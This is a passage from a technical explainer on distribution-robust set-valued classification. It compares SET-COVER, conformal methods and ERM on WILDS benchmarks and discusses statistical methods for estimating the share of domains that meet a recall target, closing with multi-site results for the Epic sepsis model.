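$$\min_h\ \frac1N\sum_{i\in S}|h(x_i)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|G_{e,y}|}\sum_{i\in G_{e,y}}\mathbb 1\left[y\notin h(x_i)\right]\le\gamma\quad\text{for every }e\text{ and }y.$$

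The objective is the average set size. There is one constraint for each combination of domain and label, so 20 patients, each treated as a domain, and two labels give 40 constraints.

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments that reduce a loss, but set size and miss rate change only in jumps, when a label enters or leaves a set. SET-COVER therefore replaces both with continuous approximations. The network gives each label a score $h_y^\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and includes the label if the score is at least zero. The *hinge loss* $A_y(x)=\max\{0,1+h_y^\theta(x)\}$ replaces the count of included labels, and another, $M_y(x)=\max\{0,1-h_y^\theta(x)\}$, replaces the count of misses. Each hinge loss is at least as large as the count it replaces, so a network that satisfies the approximate constraints on the training data also satisfies the original ones.

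The next step moves the constraints into the loss. Each constraint gets a *Lagrange multiplier* $C_{e,y}$, which acts as a price on missing label $y$ in domain $e$:

$$L_y=\sum_{i\in S}A_y(x_i)+\sum_{e}C_{e,y}\left(\bar M_{e,y}-\gamma\right),$$

where $\bar M_{e,y}$ is the average of $M_y(x_i)$ over the examples in $G_{e,y}$.

Training lowers this loss by adjusting $\theta$ and raises the multipliers where recall is too low. Tsibulsky and colleagues made two changes for the version they used. They replaced the average $\bar M_{e,y}$ with a sum, absorbing the factor $1/|G_{e,y}|$ into the multiplier, and they stopped penalizing the network for including the correct label:

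$$L_y=\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq y}A_y(x_i)+\sum_{e}C_{e,y}\sum_{i\in G_{e,y}}M_y(x_i).$$

Removing the penalty on correct labels made training more stable. Keeping the penalty did not consistently produce smaller sets, and it moderately reduced recall on Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

Every multiplier starts at 5. After every 500 batches of training data, and again at the end of each pass through the data, the algorithm measures the actual recall $r_{e,y}$ in each training domain and updates the multiplier:

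$$\nu=1-\left(r_{e,y}-(1-\gamma)\right),\qquad C_{e,y}\leftarrow\begin{cases}2\nu\,C_{e,y}&\text{if }\nu>1,\\ \nu\,C_{e,y}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and $C=5$, a recall of 0.80 gives $\nu=1.1$ and raises the multiplier to $2\times1.1\times5=11$. A recall of 0.95 gives $\nu=0.95$ and lowers it to 4.75. The rule therefore reacts much more strongly to low recall than to high recall. If recall stays at 0.95, the multiplier needs 16 updates to fall from 11 back to 5. This tends to push recall somewhat above the target in the training domains, but makes the sets larger.

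SET-COVER requires domain labels for training examples but not for new inputs. In the WILDS experiments, it took 24% to 36% longer to train than ERM.

### Results at a 90% target

The experiments used the same datasets and domains as the ERM results in the previous section. FMoW and iWildCam have three labels each, and Camelyon17 has two. "Set size" is the median, over test domains, of the average number of labels per answer.

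| Dataset | Method | Median min-recall | Set size | Share meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 0.93 | 1.00 | 63% ± 11 |
| | Pooled, train-calibrated | 0.88 | 1.07 | 45% ± 10 |
| | Pooled, cross-validated | 0.81 | 1.24 | 33% ± 19 |
| | Robust conformal | 0.98 | 1.79 | 93% ± 5 |
| | SET-COVER | 0.96 | 1.05 | 71% ± 14 |
| FMoW | ERM | 0.76 | 1.00 | 8% ± 6 |
| | Pooled, train-calibrated | 0.81 | 1.01 | 7% ± 4 |
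| | Pooled, cross-validated | 0.83 | 1.10 | 23% ± 10 |
| | Robust conformal | 0.89 | 1.17 | 43% ± 15 |
| | SET-COVER | 0.91 | 1.10 | 72% ± 22 |
| iWildCam | ERM | 0.99 | 1.00 | 71% ± 3 |
| | Pooled, train-calibrated | 0.92 | 0.92 | 53% ± 6 |
| | Pooled, cross-validated | 0.99 | 1.14 | 73% ± 6 |
| | Robust conformal | 0.99 | 2.00 | 86% ± 7 |
| | SET-COVER | 0.99 | 1.01 | 82% ± 9 |

Pooled calibration shows most clearly that aiming for 90% recall on average does not produce 90% recall in most domains. On FMoW, its cross-validated form met the target in only 23% of domains. On Camelyon17, it met the target for 33% of patients, compared with 63% for ERM, even though it gave larger sets than ERM.

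The train-calibrated form also did worse than ERM on iWildCam. ERM already had a median min-recall of 0.99 there, and calibrating to 90% reduced it to 0.92. The method removes labels until average recall falls to 90%, so it treats the target as a level to hit instead of a minimum. The set size of 0.92 means that at least 8% of the answers at a typical camera were empty.

Robust conformal met the target for 93% of Camelyon17 patients, the highest share in the table, but its answers contained an average of 1.79 of the two possible labels. For a typical patient, at least 79% of the answers were {tumour, no tumour}. A model that ignored the image and included each label with a probability of 93% would average 1.86 labels and meet the target for nearly every patient with several hundred images of each label. The 93% share is therefore weak evidence that the model is useful. The median min-recall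 of 0.98 is better evidence, since including labels at random would give about 0.90 for the same average number of labels.

On FMoW, robust conformal met the recall target in a surprisingly low 43% of unseen domains. If the 20 calibration domains and the new domain are random draws, the new one has at most a 1-in-21 chance of needing a lower threshold than any of the others for a given label. Even with three labels, the method should then fail in at most about 14% of new domains. If each label had enough images in only ten of the 20 domains, the limit would still be about 27%. Judging from the published formulas, the likely cause is that the classifier was trained on the same images that were used to set the thresholds. Networks tend to give correct labels higher scores on training images than on new ones, which makes the thresholds too high. Calibrating on separate domains would avoid this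 but leave fewer domains for training.

SET-COVER used additional labels much more effectively. On FMoW, it had the same set size as cross-validated pooled calibration, 1.10, but met the recall target in 72% of domains, compared with 23% for pooled calibration. On iWildCam, the share of domains in which it met the target was four percentage points lower than for robust conformal, but its sets were half as large.

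### How much SET-COVER improves on ordinary training

The gain over ERM on FMoW, from 8% to 72%, amounts to about 11 or 12 of the 18 test domains and is far larger than the reported spread. On Camelyon17, the gain from 63% to 71% amounts to fewer than two of 20 patients and is smaller than either method's spread. The 11-point gain on iWildCam amounts to four or five of 40 cameras and is only slightly larger than SET-COVER's spread of 9 points.

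Tsibulsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with targets of 80% and 95%, retraining SET-COVER for each. Each share in this table is measured against the target in its row.

| Dataset | Target | ERM share | SET-COVER share (set size) | Robust conformal share (set size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 80% | 75% | 71% (1.00) | 90% (1.77) |
| | 95% | 48% | 65% (1.15) | 93% (1.94) |
| FMoW | 80% | 42% | 94% (1.01) | 50% (1.00) |
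| | 95% | 3% | 53% (1.22) | 64% (2.13) |
| iWildCam | 80% | 71% | 71% (1.00) | 76% (1.31) |
| | 95% | 70% | 77% (1.07) | 85% (2.34) |

At the 80% recall target, ERM did slightly better than SET-COVER on Camelyon17 and equally well on iWildCam. SET-COVER did better on both at 95%, where it also gave more labels. Its advantage on FMoW was large at every target. In a separate comparison with IRM, VREx, MMD and CORAL, SET-COVER met the 90% target in 68% of Camelyon17 domains, 81% of FMoW domains and 87% of iWildCam domains, more than any of those four methods. SET-COVER's gains over ERM are therefore consistent with its gains over the other methods, but the evidence is strong only for FMoW.

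Raising the target always made the sets larger, but how much larger depended on the method. When the target rose from 80% to 95% on FMoW, the average set grew from 1.01 to 1.22 labels for SET-COVER and from 1.00 to 2.13 for robust conformal. At 95%, robust conformal met the target in more FMoW domains than SET-COVER, but its sets included more than two of the three labels on average.

On FMoW, SET-COVER met the 80% target in 94% of domains, against 42% for ERM, with an average of only 1.01 labels per answer. That average doesn't prove that nearly all answers were single labels, since some may have had two labels and others none. Even so, much of the gain may come from the multipliers, which give more weight in training to labels and domains with low recall, rather than from giving several answers. A classifier that gives one answer could use the same weighting. Tsibulsky and colleagues did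 not test one, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from returning sets and how much from training for min-recall.

Another useful test would be to train SET-COVER for 95% recall and count the unseen domains where it reaches 90%. The mathematical results suggest leaving such a margin because a model that barely meets its target in training can easily miss it in a new domain. The published tables compare each model only with the target it was trained for.

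### Simulated domains with different covariances

Tsibulsky and colleagues use simulations to argue for predicting sets of labels when the relationship between features and labels is known to change across domains. The two labels are equally common. For one of them, a random number drawn for each domain shifts half of the features up and the other half down, or the reverse. A high value of a feature is therefore evidence for that label in some domains and against it in others. A weaker signal has the same direction in every domain. Each domain also has its own random covariance matrix.

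| Method | 10 features: median min-recall, set size | 10 features: share | 50 features: median min-recall, set size | 50 features: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.88, 1.00 | 39% | 0.90, 1.00 | 52% |
| Pooled, train-calibrated | 0.87, 1.02 | 30% | 0.86, 0.98 | 19% |
| Pooled, cross-validated | 0.87, 1.04 | 32% | 0.86, 1.04 | 27% |
| Robust conformal | 0.94, 1.24 | 94% | 0.90, 1.24 | 71% |
| SET-COVER | 0.94, 1.23 | 92% | 0.91, 1.18 | 68% |

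With 10 features, robust conformal and SET-COVER more than doubled ERM's share of unseen domains that met the recall target by adding a second label to roughly a quarter of the answers. Pooled calibration again did worse than ERM. SET-COVER had no clear advantage over robust conformal here, so its much smaller sets on Camelyon17 and iWildCam may depend on the data or on the larger network.

The results for the robust conformal method also fit the explanation for its low share on FMoW. With 25 calibration domains and two labels, the ranking argument gives a share of at least 92% when the classifier was not trained on the calibration domains. The method reached 94% with 10 features but only 71% with 50, where the network could more easily fit peculiarities of its 25 training domains.

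### Amazon reviews

Tsibulsky and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews by 500 people and tested on reviews by 100 others. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, to convert each review to a list of numbers, and trained a small network to predict the star rating from those numbers. The table gives the results for targets of 80% and 95%.

| Method | Set size, 80% target | Share, 80% target | Set size, 95% target | Share, 95% target |
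|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.00 | 69% | 1.00 | 69% |
| Pooled, train-calibrated | 3.75 | 56% | 4.54 | 69% |
| Pooled, cross-validated | 2.40 | 70% | 3.07 | 72% |
| Robust conformal | 4.41 | 100% | 4.69 | 100% |
| SET-COVER | 2.72 | 98% | 3.02 | 97% |

SET-COVER met both targets for almost all reviewers, but it listed about three of the five possible ratings in each answer. An answer such as {3, 4, 5} rules out a bad review and reveals little else. Robust conformal met the target for every reviewer by listing nearly all the ratings.

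ERM's median min-recall was 1.00 for every target, probably because, for most reviewers, only the five-star rating had enough reviews to be tested (see the previous section). A model that nearly always answered "five stars" would succeed for those reviewers and fail for the rest, whatever the target, which would explain why ERM's share stayed at 68% or 69%.

The same explanation fits an odd result at the 90% target. Train-calibrated pooled calibration listed 4.31 ratings on average but met the target for only 63% of reviewers, while ERM listed one rating and met it for 68%. Calibration would have cut recall for five-star reviews from nearly 100% to about 90%, and the other ratings it added would not have helped with reviewers whose only tested rating was five stars. The paper does not report how many ratings were tested for each reviewer, which would show whether this explanation is right.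 Without that information, the Amazon shares are poor evidence about min-recall over several labels.

### Conformal methods with a guarantee for most new domains

None of the experiments above comes with a guarantee for the share of domains that meet the target. Several conformal methods do give guarantees for a new domain, assuming that all domains are exchangeable. Dunn and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, guarantee coverage for a single case from a new domain, which is coverage averaged over domains. Such a guarantee implies much about the share only if it is very strict. With average coverage of 95%, up to half of domains could have a miss rate of 10% or more. To ensure that no more than a tenth do, average coverage would have to be 99%.

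Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, give a guarantee much closer to the share. Their sets satisfy

$$P\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\left[Y_j\in C(X_j)\right]\ge 1-\alpha\right]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ cases observed in a new domain. With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, at least 90% of the cases are covered in a new domain with a probability of at least 90%.

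The split version of their method applies conformal prediction twice. Developers train a classifier on some of the domains and use the others for calibration. In each calibration domain, they find the threshold that gives 90% coverage. With $m$ calibration domains, they then choose the $\lfloor\delta(m+1)\rfloor$-th lowest threshold, just as ordinary conformal prediction chooses among the scores of single cases. For 50 calibration domains and $\delta=0.1$, that is the fifth lowest. If no scores are tied, the probability of reaching 90% coverage in a new domain is then between 90% and about 92%, so the threshold is barely lower than the guarantee requires.

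With 20 calibration domains and $\delta=0.05$, the rule selects the lowest threshold, as robust conformal does. But Duchi and colleagues calibrate on domains that the classifier has not seen. With fewer than 19 domains, no threshold is low enough for a 95% guarantee, and the model must return every label.

The guarantee applies to coverage, not min-recall. Calibrating each label separately with a failure rate of $\delta/|\mathcal Y|$ would extend it to min-recall, by the same reasoning as in the theorem for Gaussian domains. For a 90% share, this requires at least 19 calibration domains if there are two labels and 29 if there are three, and every label must occur in every domain. iWildCam, which has 182 labels and treats each camera as a domain, would require at least 1,819 cameras, several times the number in the dataset. The stated probability is also an average over possible draws of the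 calibration domains. For a single draw of 50 domains, the true share typically differs from 90% by about four percentage points.

When there are few training domains, Duchi and colleagues offer an alternative to the split method that leaves out each domain in turn, trains a model on the rest, and calibrates on the domain left out. In their experiments on brain-chemistry measurements and species classification, this tended to give smaller sets than the split method with few training domains, while the split method did better with many. Both methods could give larger sets than necessary, because a threshold low enough for a difficult domain is too low for an easy one. Duchi and colleagues reduce the sets by using limited information from the new domain. Their method works with any classifier's scores, so developers could also apply it to SET-COVER, whose own recall constraints hold only in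 the training domains.

More recent methods offer other guarantees. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) allows some observations from the new domain but again guarantees average coverage for the next case from that domain. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that, in experiments with 26 domains and a coverage goal of 90%, coverage varied less across 100 test environments than with standard conformal prediction. Less variation raises the share of environments that meet a target only if typical coverage is above the target.

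*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) presents a method that selects a training domain for each new case. It selects the domain whose training examples are, on average, most similar to the new input, using a measure that gives substantial weight only to close matches. It then calibrates mainly on the similar cases in that domain. The new domain's inputs can therefore be distributed differently from any mixture of the training domains. However, the method assumes that inputs with the same features have the same label probabilities in every domain. If dark purple tissue indicates a tumour at one hospital and healthy tissue at another, and nothing else in the image distinguishes the two, that assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply.

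## How precisely a share of domains can be estimated

The benchmark shares in the last two sections come from between 18 and 100 test domains. The same models would have had different shares on other test domains. When researchers score a finished model, the domains they draw may by chance be easier or harder than usual, and the cases they have from a domain may by chance put the model on the wrong side of the recall target. Adding test domains reduces the error from the draw of domains but not the error within each domain.

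### Few domains

With 20 test domains, each domain changes the share by five percentage points. Suppose a model meets the target in 14 of them, or 70%, which is close to SET-COVER's result on Camelyon17. If the domains are independent random draws and the developers fixed the model before the test, the number of domains where it meets the target follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin.

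The *exact binomial interval* contains the true shares that are reasonably compatible with 14 successes. At its lower end, $p_L$, a result of 14 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. At its upper end, $p_U$, the same is true of 14 or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=14}^{20}\binom{20}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{20-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{14}\binom{20}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{20-i}=0.025.$$

The solutions are 45.7% and 88.1%. A model that succeeded in 14 of 20 domains might therefore fail in anywhere from about 12% to 54% of new domains.

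| Test domains | Successes | 95% interval for the true share | Lower bound if every domain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% | 74% |
| 20 | 14 | 46% to 88% | 86% |
| 40 | 28 | 53% to 83% | 93% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% | 97% |

The last column covers a model that succeeds in every tested domain. If the true share were 95%, the model would succeed in all $m$ domains with probability $0.95^m$. This is 5.1% for 58 domains and 4.85% for 59, so it takes 59 domains without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds in at least 95% of domains. With one failure it takes 93 domains, and with two it takes 124. Showing a share of at least 90% at the same confidence takes 29 domains without a failure.

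The same calculation makes the worst-domain score more useful. If 59 domains are sampled at random, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all domains reach the lowest min-recall in the sample. This holds for any distribution of min-recall and does not require a target set in advance.

For planning a test, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simple bound that holds for every true share $S$:

$$P\left[\,|\hat S-S|\ge t\,\right]\le 2e^{-2mt^2}.$$

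Setting $t=0.1$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $m=\ln(40)/0.02=184.4$, so the test needs 185 domains to keep the error below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A 5-point margin requires 738 domains. These numbers are conservative. For a 10-point margin, the usual normal approximation gives 97 domains if the true share is 50% and 35 if it is 90%, but developers don't know the true share when they plan the test.

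Few datasets have enough domains for a precise estimate. Camelyon17 has 43 patients, and FMoW has 80 combinations of region and year. iWildCam has 323 cameras, so a test on 185 of them would leave 138 for training and validation. Of the datasets compared here, only Amazon reviews, with 1,334 official test reviewers, allows a margin below 4 points.

These figures assume that the developers chose one model before the test. If they test five models on the same domains and keep the best, that model's measured share will tend to be higher than its true share. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all five models if each is allowed a fifth of the 5% error probability, which raises the requirement from 185 domains to 265. The bounds for training, discussed earlier, need many more domains because training compares far more models.

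Related domains give less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 20 test patients come from five hospitals, four from each, and the correlation in success between two patients at the same hospital is 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of patients by $1+(4-1)\times0.3=1.9$, so the 20 patients give about as much information as 10.5 independent ones. The interval for 70% success would then be nearly as wide as the one for ten domains in the table. Neighbouring years of one region in FMoW raise the same problem.

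Weighting domains unequally also reduces the effective number of domains. Suppose two of ten hospitals each treat a quarter of all patients and the other eight split the rest equally. A share weighted by patients is then about as precise as an unweighted share over 6.4 hospitals. This effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared weights.

### What the spread over five runs includes

Tsibulsky and colleagues average five runs with different random seeds and give a ± figure with each share, such as 63% ± 11 for ERM on Camelyon17. They do not state whether the test domains also changed with the seed. If all five runs used the same 20 patients, the ± figure measures only the randomness of training, and averaging the runs does not reduce the error from sampling those 20 patients.

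If each run drew fresh, independent test domains and nothing else varied, the standard deviation of the share between runs would be $\sqrt{S(1-S)/m}$.

| Dataset | Method | Share | Expected from drawing domains alone | Reported ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | ERM | 63% | 10.8 | 11 |
| | SET-COVER | 71% | 10.1 | 14 |
| FMoW | ERM | 8% | 6.4 | 6 |
| | SET-COVER | 72% | 10.6 | 22 |
| iWildCam | ERM | 71% | 7.2 | 3 |
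| | SET-COVER | 82% | 6.1 | 9 |

Two of the three ERM standard deviations almost exactly match what fresh draws of domains would produce, but the one for iWildCam is less than half the expected size. Five runs are too few to tell whether the domains changed between runs, because a standard deviation computed from five values can easily be a third of the true value or more than one and a half times it. SET-COVER's standard deviation of 22 points on FMoW is about twice the expected size, so its training probably varied a good deal from run to run, whether or not the domains changed.

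In the comparison with IRM and similar methods, SET-COVER's share on FMoW was 81% instead of 72%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But the difference amounts to fewer than two of the 18 domains, and the exact interval for 13 successes out of 18 is 47% to 90%. Such intervals are a better guide than the ± figures to how the method would do in new domains.

### Few cases within a domain

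An observed recall is also a sample proportion. Suppose a model's true recall for tumours at a hospital is 0.92, so the hospital meets a 90% target, and the test includes 100 tumour images from there. The observed recall is at least 0.90 if the model misses ten or fewer. With a miss rate of 8%, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{100}{i}\,0.08^{\,i}\;0.92^{\,100-i}=0.824.$$

The hospital would therefore appear to fail about 18% of the time. If a task has three labels, each with a true recall of 0.92 and 100 test cases, the probability that all three measured recalls are at least 0.90 falls to $0.824^3=0.560$.

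This happens because min-recall takes the lowest of several noisy numbers. Each observed recall is correct on average, but the lowest of them tends to be one that is below its true value by chance. In the example with three labels, the true min-recall is 0.92, while the observed min-recall averages 0.897, just below the target.

| Test cases per label | Chance of passing with one label | Chance of passing with three labels |
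|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 56% |
| 400 | 94% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% |

Testing more domains would not correct the error that comes from having a limited number of cases in each one. If every hospital in a country had a true recall of 0.92 for all three labels, the true share would be 100%, but a study with 100 cases per label at each hospital would report a share of about 56%. Including more hospitals would only bring the estimate closer to 56%.

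Chance can also make a failing domain pass. A hospital with a single tested label and a true recall of 0.88 has a 33% chance of a measured recall of 0.90 or more with 100 cases. With three such labels, the chance that all three reach 0.90 is below 4%, so false passes offset only a small part of the false failures. When many domains lie near the target and each has several labels, the measured share will usually be too low.

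The problem is small when a domain's true recall is far from the target. A domain with three labels, 100 cases of each, and a true recall of 0.95 on every label passes about 97% of the time. In the iWildCam results for ERM, almost no camera had a min-recall between 80% and 95%, so noise within cameras probably changed the share very little. The share for FMoW is more sensitive to this noise, because about a third of its domains had an observed min-recall between 80% and 90% under ERM, and the true min-recall of some of these may have met the target.

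These calculations treat the test cases as independent, but photos from one camera-trap burst are nearly identical, and neighbouring squares of tissue come from the same tumour. If 100 photos came from ten bursts and the model got each burst entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard deviation of the observed recall would be 8.6 percentage points instead of 2.7. The number of bursts or animal visits is then a better guide to precision than the number of photos.

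### The cost of dropping small domains

The usual remedy is to leave out domains or labels with too little data. Tsibulsky and colleagues left out labels with fewer than 100 examples in a domain. In their July 2026 paper on the LADDER method, Jiang and colleagues found the worst-camera score on iWildCam too brittle and kept only the 35 cameras with at least 50 photos. They describe the score as "nearly degenerate" both with and without the cameras that have fewer photos.

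Filtering out cameras with too few photos also changes which cameras the share describes. The official iWildCam test set has 48 cameras, so keeping 35 removes 27% of them. If a model meets a recall target at 28 of the 35, its share is 80%, but its share of all 48 could be anywhere from 58% to 85%, depending on its recall at the 13 removed cameras. The exact binomial interval for 28 of 35 does not include this uncertainty, because it applies only to cameras that take enough photos.

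The missing domains may well be the hardest. A small clinic might have older equipment, and a camera in a remote habitat might photograph species that are rare elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues point out that iWildCam cameras with few photos also tend to have very uneven numbers of each species and to lack some species altogether. They don't show that the model does worse on these cameras, which would be hard to show with so few photos. Because sample size varies along with these other differences, they studied its effect only in simulations, where they could vary it alone.

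Filtering by label can also make the test easier. If a hospital has 5,000 images of healthy tissue and 60 of tumour, a minimum of 100 images per label leaves only healthy tissue to test.

Medical researchers also use a minimum of 100, but not always for each site. In *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia*, a study of a model for patients with fever and a low white-cell count, researchers aimed for at least 100 patients with the predicted outcome across all datasets combined. They calculated performance in each dataset and averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Small datasets therefore have less influence on the average but remain in the analysis.

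### Intervals for each domain

Researchers can keep small domains in the analysis by allowing some to be classified as undecided. They calculate lower and upper confidence bounds for each domain's recall. A domain is a success if the lower bound is at or above the target, a failure if the upper bound is below the target, and undecided otherwise.

With 100 cases of a label, a 90% target and one-sided 95% bounds, an observed recall of 96% or more counts as a success, because a model with a true recall of exactly 90% would miss four or fewer cases only 2.4% of the time. An observed recall of 84% or less counts as a failure, because the same model would miss 16 or more cases only 4.0% of the time. Anything from 85% to 95% is undecided. A label with fewer than 29 cases can never count as a success, because even with 28 cases, a model with a true recall of 90% would find all of them more than 5%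 of the time.

When there are several labels, a domain succeeds if every label passes this test. Declaring that a domain fails requires a stricter bound for each label, because with many labels at least one is likely to appear to fail by chance.

Suppose that, of 20 hospitals, nine meet the recall target, four miss it and seven are undecided. The share of these 20 hospitals that meet the target plausibly lies between 45% and 80%. A range is less convenient than a single figure, but it shows readers that more test cases from the seven undecided hospitals would help. This range doesn't include the additional error from sampling only 20 hospitals.

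### Comparing two models on the same domains

A comparison of two models can be more precise than an estimate of either model's share. If both are tested on the same domains, an unusually hard hospital lowers both shares, and only the domains where one model meets the recall target and the other misses it help show which is better.

Suppose model A succeeds at 14 of 20 hospitals and model B at 8 of 20. If the models were tested on two separate groups of hospitals, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p=0.11$). But suppose they were tested on the same 20 hospitals, and A succeeded at all eight where B did and at six more. If the models were equally good, each of those six hospitals would be as likely to be a success for B alone as for A alone, and the probability that all six are successes for the same model is $2\times0.5^6=0.031$. This is the exact form of *McNemar's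 test*. If A had instead succeeded at eight hospitals where B failed, and B at two where A failed, the shares would be the same but $p$ would be 0.11 again. The two shares are therefore not enough to judge the difference, and a paper should also report how often each model succeeded where the other failed.

The shares alone are nearly enough to judge SET-COVER's gain on FMoW. In a typical run, ERM met the target in one or two of the 18 domains and SET-COVER in about 13. Even if SET-COVER failed in both domains where ERM succeeded, 13 domains would favour SET-COVER and two would favour ERM, giving $p=0.007$. This assumes that both methods faced the same domains and that the domains were independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring years. On Camelyon17 the gain was fewer than two patients. Even when no domain favours the other model, at least six must favour one for the test to give a $p$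 below 0.05, so a gain of two patients can't be convincing however the results pair up.

Jiang and colleagues paired their results by random seed instead of by domain. On FMoW, LADDER had an average accuracy of 50.19%, against 49.98% for a variant that chose its weights separately for each image, and the paired interval for the difference included zero. Pairing by seed helps separate the effect of the method from random variation between training runs, but every run used the same test data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the result would hold in other places.

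Researchers can also compare the difference in min-recall at each domain, which usually needs fewer domains to detect a consistent improvement.

### Random-effects models

Medical statisticians have long dealt with results that vary both because sites differ and because each site has a limited number of patients. A *random-effects model* estimates the two parts separately. In its simplest form, site $i$ has a true performance $\mu_i$, and the study observes $Y_i$, which differs from $\mu_i$ by sampling noise of known variance $s_i^2$:

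$$Y_i\sim N(\mu_i,\,s_i^2),\qquad \mu_i\sim N(\mu,\,\tau^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over sites and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true performance between sites.

Suppose 20 hospitals each have 100 tumour images, and their observed recalls have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.035. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.027. Variances add, so the standard deviation of true recall is $\tau=\sqrt{0.035^2-0.027^2}$, or about 0.022. If true recall is roughly normal, about 82% of hospitals have a true recall of at least 0.90. Observed recalls are more spread out, so only about 72% of hospitals would appear to meet the target. The model removes this small-sample bias without dropping any hospital.

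The estimated share remains uncertain because there are only 20 hospitals. The standard deviation of 0.035 has a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.051. At the lower end, noise explains all the variation and every hospital meets the target, while at the upper end only about 68% do.

Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, used this approach to estimate the probability that a medical prediction model performs well in a new population. That probability is a close relative of the share of domains meeting a target. They required two things at once:

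- A *C statistic* of at least 0.7. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it.
- A *calibration slope* between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

They calculated both measures in each study and used *bootstrapping*, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the patients, to estimate how noisy each measure was and how strongly their errors were correlated. They then fitted a random-effects model to both measures jointly and used the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a new population meets both requirements.

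For a model of breast cancer mortality, this probability was 0.22 when doctors used the model unchanged and 0.67 when they first adjusted its baseline risk to the new population. Calibration was excellent on average even without the adjustment, but it varied so much between populations that it would probably be inadequate in a new one.

Their other example was a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, from the patient's sex, whether they had recently had surgery or bed rest, and whether their calf was swollen. The data came from 12 studies of 153 to 1,768 patients each, with 10,002 patients in total. Snell and colleagues fitted the model on 11 studies and tested it on the twelfth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every study. The average C statistic was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.71, and $\tau$ was about 0.02.

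The confidence interval describes only the average. For a new population, they use a *prediction interval*, which also includes the variation between populations:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{N-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

With $N=12$ studies, the multiplier $t_{10}$ is 2.23. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.01, so the prediction interval runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.74. By the same formula, a new population has about a one-in-three chance of a C statistic of 0.7 or more. Adding the requirement on the calibration slope reduced the probability of good performance to 0.03, even after adjusting the baseline risk.

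Applied to min-recall, this method treats each label's recall as one measure and estimates the probability that all of them reach the target in a new domain. This requires a joint model because the recalls are related. A hospital where the classifier calls too many images "tumour" has high recall for tumours and low recall for healthy tissue, so multiplying the probabilities that each recall reaches the target would give the wrong answer.

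Recall also needs a suitable scale. It can't exceed 1, but a normal distribution with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.03 puts 16% of domains above 1. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* examines which scale brings the variation between studies closest to normal for the C statistic and measures of calibration. For recall $r$, a common choice is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, on which a 90% target becomes $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A model that works directly with the numbers of hits and misses can also handle a hospital with perfect recall, where the log-odds would be infinite.

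Changing the scale does not help if the domains fall into separate groups, as the iWildCam cameras did under ERM. A single bell curve fitted to such data would place many cameras at values where there are none, and the estimated probability of meeting a 90% target would depend more on the curve's shape than on the data. Smoothing the observed results, as Eastwood and colleagues do for quantiles of loss, avoids assuming a bell curve for the whole distribution, but they note that the amount of smoothing is still an assumption about how bad the worst domains can be.

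Researchers can test such assumptions by leaving out domains. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* recommends this for predictions of a medical test's precision in a new population, because predictions checked only against the studies used to make them tend to look more accurate than they are. To check an estimated share of hospitals, an analyst would fit the random-effects model to all hospitals but one, calculate a 95% prediction interval for the recall at the hospital left out, and repeat this for every hospital. If far fewer than 95% of the observed recalls fall inside their intervals, after allowing for the noise in each recall, the model understates how much hospitals differ.

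## Results from hospitals, camera traps and satellite images, site by site

Medical prediction models usually produce a risk score, and each hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Lowering this threshold raises recall, which medical papers call *sensitivity*, but also causes more false alarms. A hospital can meet almost any recall target if its staff are willing to check enough alerts, much as a set-valued predictor can by listing more labels. A fair comparison between hospitals needs either the same threshold everywhere or a count of the false alarms each hospital must accept to reach the target.

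### The Epic sepsis model at four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, released a model that warns staff about patients at risk. University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own patients in 2021 and found that it missed two thirds of those with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

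A 2023 study compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

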